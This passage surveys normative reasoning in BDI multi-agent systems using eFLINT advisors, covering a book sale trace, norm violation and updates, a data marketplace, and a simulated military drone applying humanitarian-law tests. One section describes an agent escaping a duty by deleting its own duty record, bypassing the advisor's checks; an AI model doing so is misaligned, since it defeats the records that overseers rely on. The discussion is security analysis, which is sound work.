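The standard interpreter can also derive the wrong duties. In *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) describe a rule that makes an administrator the controller of any dataset that no one else controls. Anyone who opens a dataset must notify its controllers within ten time steps. Amy takes control of a set of X-rays, and then Bob opens it. Bob should have to notify only Amy, but the interpreter had already made the administrator a controller and did not withdraw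 this conclusion, so Bob has to notify both. Renaming the type `user` to `agent` changes the result. The problem arises with rules that depend on something being false. The sale norms contain none, but an advisor with more complex norms could notify its parent of duties that don't exist.

Even when it derives consequences forwards, the server sends information only in reply to a request, so it will not detect that a deadline has passed until someone reports the time. Mohajeri Parizi suggests triggering a clock event at regular intervals. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' 2020 design, the claimant can start a timer when a duty begins and report to the normative actor when the timer runs out.

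The server also depends on its users for missing information. If a norm writer declares a type "open", eFLINT does not treat unknown facts of that type as false. When a request depends on such a fact, the server stops, leaves the state unchanged and reports which fact is missing. The parent can then find out and try again. The legal reasoner in Cardoso and colleagues' smart home could not report missing information.

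### A book sale, step by step

Mohajeri Parizi's example is the sale of a book. The buyer needs "Book1", considers 5 a fair price and has 10. Its initial goal is to start an advisor, which loads the sale norms into a new eFLINT server. The following trace uses a shop that offers the book for 5:

| Step | Institutional state afterwards | Messages | Buyer's new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop makes an offer | Buyer has the power to accept; no duties | Shop to buyer: offer. Buyer to advisor: record the offer | Consider buying |
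| Buyer sends its acceptance | Unchanged | Buyer to shop: acceptance | None |
| Shop acknowledges it | Buyer must pay 5; shop must deliver the book | Shop to buyer: acknowledgement. Buyer to advisor: record the acceptance. Advisor to buyer: both duties | Pay the shop |
| Buyer pays | Shop must deliver the book | Buyer to advisor: record the payment. Advisor to buyer: duty to pay has ended | None |
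| Shop delivers | No duties | Buyer to advisor: record the delivery. Advisor to buyer: duty to deliver has ended | None |

When the offer arrives, the buyer asks its advisor to record it, and eFLINT enables `accept(buyer, shop, "Book1", 5)`. The advisor sends no notice because no duty has changed. The buyer then adopts the goal of considering the offer. It needs the book, the price is fair and it has enough money, so it sends an acceptance to the shop and stores a belief that the acceptance is pending.

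At this point the buyer has sent a message but has not yet accepted the offer as far as its norms are concerned. It reports the acceptance to the advisor only after the shop acknowledges it:

```
+acknowledge(accept(Item, Price)) : pending(accept(Item, Price)) =>
   -pending(accept(Item, Price));
   #achieve("BuyerAdvisor",
            perform(accept(Self, Source, Item, Price))).
```

`Self` is the buyer and `Source` is the agent that sent the acknowledgement. (The published listing uses `Buyer` instead of `Source`, but the listing never assigns it a value, and the sale norms require the seller there.) If the shop never replies, the acceptance stays pending and the buyer has no duty to pay. Other buyers could instead report the acceptance as soon as they send it. The buyer's script determines when to report, and the eFLINT norms stay the same either way.

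Recording the acceptance creates two duties, and the advisor tells the buyer about both. The buyer is the claimant of the duty to deliver, so it only stores a belief that it expects the book. It is the holder of the duty to pay, and reacts by adopting a goal:

```
+duty_to_pay(Debtor, Creditor, Price) :
   Source == "BuyerAdvisor" && Debtor == Self =>
   !pay(Creditor, Price).
```

The context checks that the notice came from the buyer's own advisor and that the buyer is the one who has to pay. Without this check, a dishonest agent could send the buyer a false `duty_to_pay` message and receive the buyer's money.

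The buyer has 10, so its first plan for `!pay` is applicable. It pays the shop and then reports the payment, which ends the duty. The second plan is for a buyer without enough money. Mohajeri Parizi left it unwritten but suggests that the buyer could return the item, borrow, or ask another agent to pay. When the book arrives, the buyer deletes its expectation and reports the delivery. The sale norms allow payment and delivery in either order.

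The buyer and its advisor exchange eight messages during the sale, four in each direction. Two requests to a governor with two reasoners would take more than eight.

The trace assumes that the norm reasoner already has the fact `seller(shop)`, because only a registered seller can make an offer. Neither the buyer's script nor the sale norms add this fact, so the designer has to supply it. eFLINT 4, the current version, derives enabled acts only from values already registered, so the designer would also have to register the buyer, the book and the price before the offer.

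The sale norms work for this one purchase but would cause errors in a busier market. The duty to pay contains the buyer, the seller and the price, but not the item. Suppose the buyer accepts two different books from the shop at 5 each before paying for either. eFLINT stores each fact only once, so the second acceptance adds a duty to deliver but no new duty to pay. The advisor has no new debt to report, and a single payment of 5 ends the only recorded one. Adding the item to both the duty to pay and the act of paying would solve this. The offer also stays open after the buyer accepts it, so the buyer could accept it again unless the norm writer makes `accept` terminate itself.

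### Adopting, dropping, ignoring and violating norms

An agent adopts a set of norms by starting an advisor with `#spawn_advisor` and drops the norms by stopping the advisor with `#despawn`. It can have several advisors, each with its own norms, and can start or stop them while running. Mohajeri Parizi suggests that an agent could keep a score of how useful a set of norms has been and drop the set if the score falls too low.

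A buyer that stops its advisor after accepting the book still owes the debt but loses its own record of it, though the shop may have an advisor that still records it. A crash could also erase the buyer's record if it exists only in the server's memory. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller describe a case management system for civil servants in which two ways of storing such records were compared. Keeping them in the interpreter was faster, while keeping them in a separate database let the system recover after a crash.

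An agent ignores a duty if it has no applicable plan for the notice, but it can also respond by deciding not to comply. For example, a programmer could add this plan to the buyer:

```
+duty_to_pay(Debtor, Creditor, Price) :
   Source == "BuyerAdvisor" && Debtor == Self
   && distrusts(Creditor) =>
   +withheld(Creditor, Price).
```

If the buyer distrusts the shop and selects this plan, it records that it has withheld the money and never adopts the goal of paying. The duty to pay remains in the institutional state.

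Leaving this choice to the buyer preserves its autonomy, but the decision to violate a norm is hard to see because it depends on the contexts of individual plans and on the selection function. In ν-BDI and N-Jason, by contrast, norms have weights or priorities that can be inspected. Mohajeri Parizi accepts that agents should express this choice more transparently and proposes stating preferences between goals and obligations in the agent's language.

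The advisor's cycle also lets an agent escape a duty in a less legitimate way, by deleting it. Duties are facts, and when a message removes a fact, the advisor passes the message directly to the norm reasoner without consulting its plans. A buyer could therefore send a message that deletes `duty_to_pay(buyer, shop, 5)`, and its own record would no longer contain the debt. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller recommend that, for security, only acts should be able to create or end duties. eFLINT does not yet let norm writers declare this restriction, so the software around the reasoner has to enforce it.

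Agents can also use the advisor to plan ahead, because eFLINT can return to an earlier state. Before accepting an offer, the buyer could record the acceptance in its advisor, check which duties follow and then undo the change. With the sample script, however, the advisor would report these hypothetical duties as if they were real, and the buyer would adopt the goal of paying. A designer would have to hold back notifications during the test or run the test in a second advisor.

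### Acts that break a rule but still take effect

According to Mohajeri Parizi's description of the server, if someone triggers an act that is not enabled, eFLINT still applies the act's effects and reports a violation. It can therefore represent cases like the sales agent's forbidden sale, which still binds the owner. The sample advisor, however, checks whether an act is enabled before submitting it. If the act is not enabled, the advisor reports failure to its parent and does not send the act to eFLINT.

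Suppose the marketplace forbids offers below 8 but still treats them as binding. A norm writer could add this rule to the sale norms, using a clause from the third version of eFLINT onwards:

```
Extend Act offer
  Conditioned by price >= 8
```

If the shop then offers the book for 5, the buyer and its advisor go wrong as follows:

1. The buyer asks its advisor to record the offer. The offer is not enabled, so the advisor replies that it failed. The buyer has no plan for this reply.
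2. The buyer considers the offer anyway, because its script does not wait for the advisor's answer. It sends an acceptance, and the shop acknowledges it.
3. The buyer asks its advisor to record the acceptance. The advisor refuses again, because it has no record of an offer to accept.
4. The shop delivers the book. The advisor has no record of a duty to pay, so the buyer never adopts the goal of paying.

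If the advisor had submitted the offer, eFLINT would have reported a violation by the shop but still enabled the buyer to accept. The sale would then have created both duties. Because the advisor does not record the forbidden offer, it does not track the binding contract that follows.

The buyer reports payments and deliveries after they have happened, so refusing a report cannot prevent the act and only leaves it out of the record. The check would make sense if the buyer asked before acting, but the script already has a separate plan, `?permitted`, for such questions. A programmer could therefore let `!perform` submit every act and add a plan that passes violations on to the parent.

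Simply removing the check would cause a different problem. Suppose the buyer reports accepting an offer the shop never made. This act is not enabled either, but eFLINT would apply its effects, including a duty for the shop to deliver. The buyer should have no power to create that duty, whereas a shop that offers a book too cheaply has the power to make the offer but not the permission. The sample script blocks both acts, but without the check both would take effect.

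The norm writer can separate them in eFLINT. `Conditioned by` limits what an actor is permitted to do, while a `When` clause attached to an effect limits the actor's power to bring it about. For example, the effects of `accept` could depend on whether the matching offer exists:

```
Creates duty_to_pay()
  When Holds(accept(buyer, seller, item, price))
```

If the same condition applied to the other effects of an acceptance, an acceptance without an offer would count as a violation and create no duties. An acceptance of the shop's offer at 5 would still bind both sides.

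The behaviour of the published system may also depend on its version of eFLINT. The 2020 tool had a separate command for forcing a disabled act. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller say that effects became automatic in the third version, from 2023, but they list the advisor prototype under the second. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues' sample script never submits a disabled act, so it runs the same way in either case.

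Because of this check, the advisor never submits a forbidden act, so eFLINT cannot report one. The duties in the sale norms also have no violation conditions, so a buyer that never paid would keep its duty forever without violating it. Mohajeri Parizi proposes a market authority that responds to violations reported by its advisors. In this example, it would receive no reports until a designer changed the script and gave the duties deadlines.

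## Translating events into normative facts, and advisors that see different things

A normative advisor's record depends on what its parent reports, and the report has to use the terms of the norms. When a bank notifies the shop that money has arrived, someone has to decide whether that money was payment for the book and so counts as a `pay` act. Deciding which normative fact or act an event amounts to is called qualification. Every external reasoner depends on it, as Arkin's governor did when it treated a cemetery as a cultural landmark.

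Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish three steps in legal work. Interpretation turns a legal text into rules, qualification describes the facts of a case in the terms of those rules, and assessment works out whether the case complies. Interpretation and qualification need legal expertise and may be disputed in court. eFLINT originally automated only assessment, and even a correct assessment gives the wrong answer if the event was misclassified.

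### A bank transfer that counts as payment

Mohajeri Parizi describes two places for a rule that makes a bank transfer count as payment. A programmer can put it in the seller's plans. When the bank reports new funds, the seller decides whether they pay for a particular item and, if so, informs its advisor. A plan for the shop could look like this:

```
+funds_received(Payer, Amount) :
   Source == "Bank" && awaiting(Payer, Item, Amount) =>
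   #achieve("ShopAdvisor",
            perform(pay(Payer, Self, Amount))).
```

The context checks that the notice came from the bank and that the shop is waiting for this amount from this payer. The plan can draw on any of the shop's beliefs, such as a reference number or an earlier message. But the rule exists only in this agent's script, so another seller could classify the same transfer differently.

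Alternatively, a norm writer can put the rule in the norms. eFLINT can synchronise an event with an act, so that the act takes place whenever the event does. Mohajeri Parizi's rule looks like this with the names changed:

```
Event transfer_completed
  Related to payer, payee, price
  Syncs with pay(payer, payee, price)
    When buyer(payer) && seller(payee)
```

Here `payer` and `payee` stand for bank accounts. The shop now reports only that a transfer was completed. If the payer is a buyer and the payee is a seller, eFLINT performs `pay` in the same step, which ends the duty to pay. The link works in one direction, so a cash payment does not trigger a bank transfer. Links can also form chains. For example, a payment under the contract could count as a taxable sale under another set of norms.

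This version is easier to inspect and works the same way in every advisor that loads it, but it is cruder because it checks who the parties are and not what the transfer was for. Any transfer of 5 from the buyer to the shop ends a debt of 5, even if the buyer meant it as a deposit on something else. If a friend pays on the buyer's behalf, the transfer comes from the friend's account, so the buyer's debt stays on record.

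*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these errors. It is a programming model in which Jason agents reason about commitments, such as a seller's promise to ship an item once the buyer has paid. In its shop example, every message carries an identifier for the purchase, so two purchases at the same price stay separate. A transfer triggers the promise to ship if it is for at least the asking price and takes place within 5 seconds of the offer, so an overpayment still counts.

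Some events contain too little information to classify without context. In an auction example by van Binsbergen and colleagues, a raised hand counts as a bid, although it specifies neither an object nor a price. Under the rule, the object is the one on display, and the price is the minimum plus a fixed increment for each earlier bid. If a watch has a minimum price of 100 and the increment is 20, the fifth raised hand counts as a bid of 180. If one of the first four had not been reported, the same gesture would count as a bid of 160.

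eFLINT's developers first left this translation to outside software, then moved it into the language because they found that more convenient. They acknowledge that `Syncs with` requires legal experts to think about how a program changes state, and suggest replacing it with a simpler rule that says one action "qualifies as" another.

### Misread and missing events

If the buyer pays but the bank's notice never reaches the shop, the buyer's advisor ends the duty to pay while the shop's advisor keeps it. If the shop's norms include a deadline, its advisor will eventually report a violation by a buyer who has paid. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the shop mistakes a deposit for full payment, its advisor ends the duty, and nothing prompts the shop to ask for the rest of the money.

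Mohajeri Parizi suggests that an agent can also correct a misread event by returning eFLINT to an earlier state. This also removes everything the advisor has recorded since the mistake. If the shop recorded the deposit as payment and then recorded the delivery of the book, going back to before the payment would also erase the record of the delivery, and the shop would have to report it again.

The shop could instead restore the missing duty directly, but van Binsbergen and colleagues advise against that kind of direct access to duties for security reasons. Neither method changes what the buyer has been told or what the buyer's own advisor has recorded, so the shop would also have to send the buyer a correction.

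### A data marketplace with four partial contracts

In the book sale, the buyer and the shop follow the same norms and observe the same events. Mohajeri Parizi's next example drops both assumptions. It models a data marketplace, an organisation whose members share data, algorithms and computing power under contracts agreed in advance.

David, one of the members, wants a dataset called `final_result`. Bob has the raw data and Alice has the two algorithms needed to process it, but they do not trust each other. Both trust Charlie, who has the computing power. The four agree on the following steps:

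1. Bob sends `data1` to Charlie and Alice sends `alg1` to Charlie, in either order.
2. Charlie runs `alg1` on `data1` to produce `result1`, and sends it to Alice.
3. Alice runs `alg2` on `result1` to produce `final_result`, and sends it to David.

Mohajeri Parizi gives each member an advisor with only the part of the contract that concerns that member. Bob's part contains his duty to send `data1`, while David's contains only Alice's duty to send him `final_result`. Each member monitors the duties that others owe them, so no one has to monitor the whole system. A central coordinator that told each member what to do next would need to observe every action, work out a complete plan and take account of policies that members may want to keep private.

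All four members run the same agent script, and their advisors also share a script. A designer can therefore set up a different collaboration by writing new contracts, without changing the agents. When an advisor reports a duty to send data, the agent checks whether it is the sender. If so, it sends the data immediately. Otherwise, it expects another member to send the data.

Charlie's exchange with his advisor goes as follows:

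| What happens | Charlie reports | The advisor replies |
|---|---|---|
| The contract starts | The start | Expect `alg1` from Alice; expect `data1` from Bob |
| One package arrives | Its arrival | Stop expecting it |
| The other package arrives | Its arrival | Stop expecting it; new duty to compute `result1` |
| Charlie runs the algorithm | The computation | Duty to compute has ended; new duty to send `result1` |
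| Charlie sends `result1` to Alice | The transfer | Duty to send has ended |

Charlie exchanges only three packages with the other members. Counting each notice separately, he exchanges 13 messages with his advisor.

The shared script classifies packages by name. If Bob sent an empty file called `data1`, Charlie would report that the data had arrived, and his advisor would end Bob's duty. The script also reports a package as sent without waiting for confirmation. If the network lost `data1`, Bob's advisor would end his duty while Charlie's advisor would still expect the data. The book buyer avoided a similar problem by waiting for the shop's acknowledgement before reporting its acceptance.

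### The same duty at different times

Even when every package arrives, the advisors do not record duties at the same time. The four contracts produce these differences:

| Duty | When the member who owes it has it on record | When the member who is owed it has it on record |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sends `data1` to Charlie | From the start | From the start |
| Alice sends `alg1` to Charlie | From the start | From the start |
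| Charlie sends `result1` to Alice | Once Charlie has computed it | Once Alice has sent `alg1` |
| Alice sends `final_result` to David | Once Alice has computed it | From the start |

David expects `final_result` as soon as the contract begins, but Alice's advisor does not recognise a duty to send it until after Charlie has sent `result1`. (Mohajeri Parizi's discussion dates this duty from the moment Charlie sends `result1`, but Alice's contract first gives her a duty to compute the final result, and adds the duty to send it when she has finished.) Similarly, Alice expects `result1` as soon as she has sent her algorithm, even if Charlie is still waiting for Bob's data and has no duty to send her anything.

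Mohajeri Parizi considers such differences neither good nor bad in themselves, but says designers need to be aware of them. They would matter more if the duties had deadlines. Suppose David's version of the contract gave Alice ten days from the start, while Alice's version gave her ten days from the arrival of `result1`. David's advisor could then report a violation while Alice's advisor showed that she still had time.

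In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) call the property missing here "commitment alignment". Agents are aligned if they draw compatible conclusions about their commitments without a central record. Tosca takes a set of commitments and generates a message protocol that supports alignment. In the marketplace, a suitable protocol might require Charlie or Alice to tell David when `result1` is ready.

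Azorus could remove part of the difference, because its commitments can exist before they fall due. Alice's promise to David could begin with the contract and take effect when Charlie sends `result1`, so both would record the same promise. But David still could not tell when it took effect, because Azorus agents infer a commitment's state from messages they have sent or received, and Charlie's message goes only to Alice. The shop example in Chopra and colleagues has a similar gap, since the seller's promise to ship depends on a transfer message that the bank sends to the seller but not the buyer.

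According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, organisations that exchange data need to agree on which norms apply, background facts such as who belongs to which organisation, what has happened, and what the reasoner decided. Separate advisors do not guarantee agreement on any of these.

### Who is accountable if Bob sends nothing

If Bob never sends `data1`, Charlie cannot compute `result1`, Alice cannot compute `final_result`, and David receives nothing. David's advisor shows one unfulfilled duty, Alice's, and has no record of Bob or Charlie. Alice's advisor shows no duty to David, only that Charlie owes her `result1`. Only Bob's and Charlie's advisors show the original failure.

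Mohajeri Parizi argues that accountability depends on what the members agreed. If they agreed that each member is accountable only once the earlier tasks are complete, Bob would be at fault but Alice and Charlie would not. However, David could not establish this from his own record. The members would need to take further steps before the contract began, and to keep logs or monitor more of the process so that an auditor could trace the failure.

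Under full delegation, if the marketplace's policies allowed it, Alice would promise David the final result regardless of what the others did. David could hold her to that promise without monitoring anyone else. Alice would bear the risk that Bob would fail. Bob does not appear in her part of the contract, so she would need a separate agreement to recover her losses from him or Charlie.

In the published example, neither agreement would apply automatically. Like the duties in the book sale, they have no violation conditions, so David's advisor would never report a violation.

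*JustAct+* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) offers another way to handle partial views. An agent must justify each action with a set of policy statements that proves the action is permitted under a shared agreement. Others can check this proof without seeing every policy in the system, so agents with different information always agree on whether an action was permitted. The team built a prototype and used it to reproduce Brane, an existing system for processing medical data across organisations.

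This approach could settle a dispute about whether Charlie was allowed to process `data1`, but it would not help with Bob's failure to send it. Esterhuyse and colleagues define an agent as well-behaved for as long as all its actions are permitted. Bob meets this definition because he has taken no action.

### Changing norms while the system runs

Mohajeri Parizi describes three ways to change norms without stopping the system. The simplest is to replace the advisor with one that uses the new norms. The new advisor starts its own record, so a buyer with unpaid debts would have to transfer them to it or report the sales again.

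Rewriting the advisor's plans keeps the record and changes how the advisor responds to events. For example, a programmer could add a plan that passes violations on to the parent. ASC2 allows such changes while an agent is running.

An agent can also tell its advisor to change the norms themselves, because eFLINT accepts new types and extensions at run time. Mohajeri Parizi gives the example of adding a violation condition to the duty to pay, which the original sale norms lack. It could be written like this:

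```
Fact overdue Identified by buyer * seller * price

Extend Duty duty_to_pay
  Violated when overdue()
```

Once someone records that the buyer's debt of 5 to the shop is overdue, eFLINT reports the duty as violated. The new condition also covers debts that existed before the change, because eFLINT checks it against every active duty of that type. A norm writer who wanted to exempt earlier sales would have to write that exemption into the condition.

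Extensions are better suited to tightening rules than relaxing them. A duty can have several violation conditions, and meeting any one of them violates the duty. Adding a shorter deadline therefore works, but adding a longer one has no effect while the shorter one remains. To lengthen the deadline, the norm writer would have to declare the duty again, which overrides the earlier version, or change the facts the condition depends on.

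Redefining a duty can cause problems for duties already on record. If a norm writer changed the duty to pay so that it included the item, existing debts would lack that information. Van Binsbergen and colleagues have not yet demonstrated how eFLINT could convert old records to a new format. Each advisor also needs its own update, and until both have it, the buyer's advisor and the shop's may disagree about whether a payment is overdue.

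None of these methods determines who is entitled to change the norms. The sale norms, for example, would not stop a buyer from giving its advisor a new version in which the buyer owed nothing. Legal theory distinguishes primary rules, which tell people how to act, from secondary rules, which govern how primary rules are made and changed. Mohajeri Parizi notes that eFLINT, like most normative frameworks, mainly models primary rules, and he presents his methods only as a starting point.

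JustAct+ can restrict who contributes which rules. In one example, only Bob can state that Bob deletes a dataset. If another agent includes that rule in a message, the resulting policy is invalid and cannot justify an action. The agreements that all justifications depend on can also change, but the agents have to synchronise them outside the framework.

Recent systems test parts of this process. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe a case management system for civil servants that generates its buttons and form fields from the eFLINT norms, so its interface changes when the norms do. *Normative control for data access in healthcare research* presents a system that tracks duties through several states, handles deadlines and sends notifications about how long data may be kept. The system was evaluated by running research workflows on a medical registry. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data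 Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) uses eFLINT to represent data protection law and suggests that a language with a search function could help users find a legal basis for a stated purpose, which would assist with qualification.

The most advanced use is the Products and Data Exchange, the Dutch platform whose rules van Binsbergen and colleagues used in their speed tests. It has been live since October 2025. Its governance component uses eFLINT to check data transactions against the platform's own rules and the EU's privacy regulation, the GDPR. Its GDPR checks focus on whether the parties have agreed on a lawful purpose for processing the data.

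The developers continually extend and revise the rules, which is evidence that a working service can keep its norms up to date. The platform does not show that norms can change partway through a case, because it uses the Clingo version of eFLINT, which cannot yet accept extensions while running. The speed tests also started from scenarios already written in eFLINT. The code that connects eFLINT to the platform is not public, so outsiders cannot check how it translates a real data transaction into eFLINT.

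## Settling conflicts between norms, advisors and goals

An agent can have a correct, up-to-date record of its norms and still not know what to do. Two norms may conflict, or several lawful actions may serve its goals to different degrees. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat these as separate problems. In their model, norms are constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values are objectives, which an action can promote to a greater or lesser degree:

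```
AR(s)     = the actions that the norms accept in situation s
choice(s) = the action a in AR(s) with the highest value v(s, a)
```

If AR(s) is empty, the agent has no acceptable action under the norms. Sileno and Zurek call this an unresolved normative conflict. When norms come from several sources, each source has its own set of acceptable actions, and a conflict arises if no action is in every set.

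Suppose the marketplace buyer has 3, owes the shop 5 today and must not borrow. If a loan is the only way to raise the money, the buyer can fulfil the duty to pay only by breaking the ban on borrowing. Waiting does not resolve the conflict, because Sileno and Zurek count inaction as a choice, and waiting violates the duty to pay.

The definition also depends on whether actions are permitted or forbidden by default. If they are permitted, the designer has to make each obligation rule out the alternatives. Otherwise the buyer could leave its debt unpaid and stay within AR(s), since no norm expressly forbids waiting. If they are forbidden, AR(s) can be empty because nobody wrote a norm for the situation. The agent then needs a new norm, and a method for choosing between existing ones would not help.

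To resolve a real conflict, the agent has to relax at least one norm. Sileno and Zurek argue that it should decide how to do this case by case, guided by values. For example, a rule might let the buyer borrow only if the loan prevented a loss above some threshold. Their paper sketches a general framework and leaves the exact procedure open.

### Discarding unlawful options before choosing

The simplest procedure is to discard the unlawful options and let the agent choose among the rest. Mohajeri Parizi tests this on a simulated military drone, in a thesis chapter that extends *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022). The drone is a BDI agent whose advisor holds rules from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. He does not address whether anyone should build such weapons.

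Each option *d* has two values on a scale from −1 to 1. MA(*d*) is the military advantage the drone expects from it. CIV(*d*) is the expected well-being of civilians, which falls as the harm to them rises. The advisor applies three tests:

```
Article 57(3):    no other option e has MA(e) = MA(d) and CIV(e) > CIV(d)
Proportionality:  MA(d) ≤ p × CIV(d)
Minimisation:     MA(d) × CIV(d) ≥ MA(e) × CIV(e) for every other option e
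```

When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The coefficient *p* sets how much harm is acceptable for a given advantage, and someone has to choose its value beforehand.

If an option passes all three tests, the advisor tells the drone that it is lawful. The drone then uses a preference written in its own script:

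```
target(D1) >> target(D2) :-
    evma(D1, V1) && evma(D2, V2) && V1 > V2.
```

The symbol `>>` means "is preferred to", and `evma` is the expected military advantage. The drone therefore picks the lawful option with the greatest expected advantage. Its script contains no legal rules, so a change in the law affects only the advisor.

Mohajeri Parizi ran the system on four fictional districts with six options each and *p* set to 1. These options show how the tests work:

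| District | Option | MA | CIV | MA × CIV | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Minimisation |
| A | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | Article 57(3), minimisation |
| A | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | None |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Proportionality |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | Minimisation |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | None |
| C | 5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | Proportionality, minimisation |
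| D | 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | None |

The drone has one lawful option in each of Districts A and C. In District C, an attack that would kill the enemy's president along with 150 civilians fails the tests. In District D, the drone has two lawful options because their products tie at 0.45. It chooses option 2, which offers the greater military advantage, although that option would kill four civilians and option 4 would kill one.

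The drone's preference mattered only in District D. Only the options with the highest product pass the minimisation test, so the drone can choose only when two of them tie. Mohajeri Parizi acknowledges that ties are rare unless the system treats nearly equal values as the same. The tie in District D was partly due to chance, because he randomly adjusted and rounded the values. If the CIV for option 2 had been 0.74, only option 4 would have been lawful, and at 0.76 only option 2 would have been.

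Sileno and Zurek point out that a designer can turn an objective into a norm by obliging the agent to choose the best option. The minimisation test does this. The norms almost always determine the final choice, although the design appears to leave it to the agent.

### A lawful attack ruled out by an unlawful one

District B has no lawful option. Option 4 passes the proportionality and Article 57(3) tests but fails minimisation, because option 2 has a higher product. Option 2 is disproportionate, so the drone may not choose it either. Mohajeri Parizi describes this interaction and considers the results correct.

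The legal duty gives little support for such a comparison. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe it as a duty to minimise harm as far as feasible when there is a choice of weapons or methods. An unlawful attack is not a real alternative for a commander. The advisor could instead apply the proportionality test first and compare only the options that pass. In District B, these are options 4 and 6, with products of 0.03 and 0.025, so option 4 would become lawful.

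But option 4 is a bad attack because its weapon is too weak for the target, so it would kill two civilians for almost no military gain. The published encoding blocks it, but for the wrong reason. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) includes a further test that removes options below a minimum advantage set by the commander. With that test added, the advisor could compare only proportionate options and still reject option 4.

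The underlying problem is the thesis's proportionality formula. In law, a greater military advantage can justify more incidental harm, which Kwik and colleagues express by dividing harm by advantage and requiring the result to stay below a ceiling. In the thesis, a greater advantage makes the test harder to pass, and Option 4 in District B counts as proportionate because its advantage is so small. If CIV is 0.4, an option with an advantage of 0.3 passes and one with 0.5 fails.

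Kwik and colleagues also use the ratio of harm to advantage for minimisation, choosing the option with the lowest ratio. If any option is below the ceiling, the one with the lowest ratio is too, so a disproportionate option can never rule out a proportionate one. The puzzle in District B therefore does not arise. Since the thesis defines CIV as the inverse of harm, the equivalent proportionality test would be MA × CIV ≥ 1/*p*. The designer would have to choose a new *p*, because none of the 24 options would pass with *p* = 1.

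Multiplying the two values causes another problem if both are negative, which the scale allows. An option that scored −0.9 for both would have a product of 0.81, higher than any in the table, and would pass all three tests at *p* = 1. None of the options in the simulation has a negative value, so the problem could not appear in the experiment.

### The difficulty of valuing the options

Mohajeri Parizi concludes that the main difficulty is valuing the options, and that the legal reasoning is comparatively simple. District D supports this conclusion, since a difference of 0.01 in one value changes which attack is lawful.

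Zurek and colleagues reach the same conclusion and explain why the values are hard to set. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but reasonable commanders could disagree about whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The law allows for this disagreement by asking what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the same circumstances, whereas a program that applies the three tests needs numerical values.

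They suggest that a designer could obtain one by writing a formula based on factors such as the weapon and the number of civilians nearby, or by training a model on outcomes that people have scored. Both methods bring human judgement into the system before the legal tests begin. Mohajeri Parizi leaves open whether a suitable model is feasible, and his simulation uses values supplied in advance.

Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit so that people can check them afterwards, but they accept less transparent methods for valuing the options. An investigator could see that an attack failed a test because 0.5 is greater than 0.4, but might not be able to find out why the civilian value was 0.4.

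### Replacing eFLINT with Prolog

Mohajeri Parizi first wrote the legal rules in eFLINT, but the version he used was not optimised for this kind of encoding and ran slowly. Two of the tests compare each option with all the others, and eFLINT recomputes the consequences after every update. He therefore wrote the rules again in Prolog, which every ASC2 agent already contains. The drone received the same kind of message from either advisor, which supports his claim that designers can change the norm reasoner without rewriting the agent.

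Because Prolog does not derive facts unprompted, the new advisor needs plans that run the tests whenever the expected outcome of an option changes and report the result to the drone:

```
+outcome(D,_,_,_) : target(D) =>
   !update_values(D);
   !update_dav(D).
```

Here `update_dav` checks whether option `D` is lawful. The published excerpt checks only the option whose outcome has changed, but a new option can also make an earlier one unlawful. In District A, the options arrive one at a time. Options 2, 3 and 4 are each the best so far when they arrive, so the advisor reports each as lawful. Unless another part of the program rechecks the earlier options, all three would remain marked as lawful. Options 3 and 4 offer the same military advantage, so the drone might choose option 3, which is unlawful.

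The advisor could avoid this by checking every option after each change, as eFLINT does automatically. Mohajeri Parizi inspected the facts in the advisor after all the options had arrived, so the results would not show whether the drone had kept an outdated approval. The excerpt also calculates *p* × CIV but then compares the advantage with CIV alone, a mistake that has no effect when *p* is 1.

### Arguments among stakeholders

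All the drone's norms come from one body of law. When sources disagree, Cardoso and colleagues' arbiter chooses between them by weight or rank, without examining their reasons. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a system that does compare the reasons. Each stakeholder supplies a set of norms, and the system uses these to build arguments that can attack one another.

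In their original version of the smart-home scenario, the home detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing it is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The system constructs five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content | Values promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking is bad behaviour, which parents should handle without the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
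| B | Law | Smoking by a minor is illegal, so the home should alert the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers and protect their privacy, so the home should not alert the police | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour | None |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | None |

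The system resolves the dilemma in four steps:

1. It identifies the attacks. A and C contradict the conclusion of B. D accepts that the child is smoking but attacks the step from smoking to illegality. E attacks D's assumption that the purpose is medical.
2. It accepts E, which nothing attacks, and therefore rejects D.
3. It looks for the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and can answer every attack from outside. There are two, {B, E} and {A, C, E}.
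4. It compares the values that the two sets promote.

The third step leaves a dilemma, because the home should alert the police under one set but not under the other. If the smoking were medical, E would be absent and D would defeat B. Only {A, C, D} would remain, and the home would not call the police. Cardoso and colleagues' protocol has no equivalent of D, because one reasoner cannot challenge the grounds for another's suggestion.

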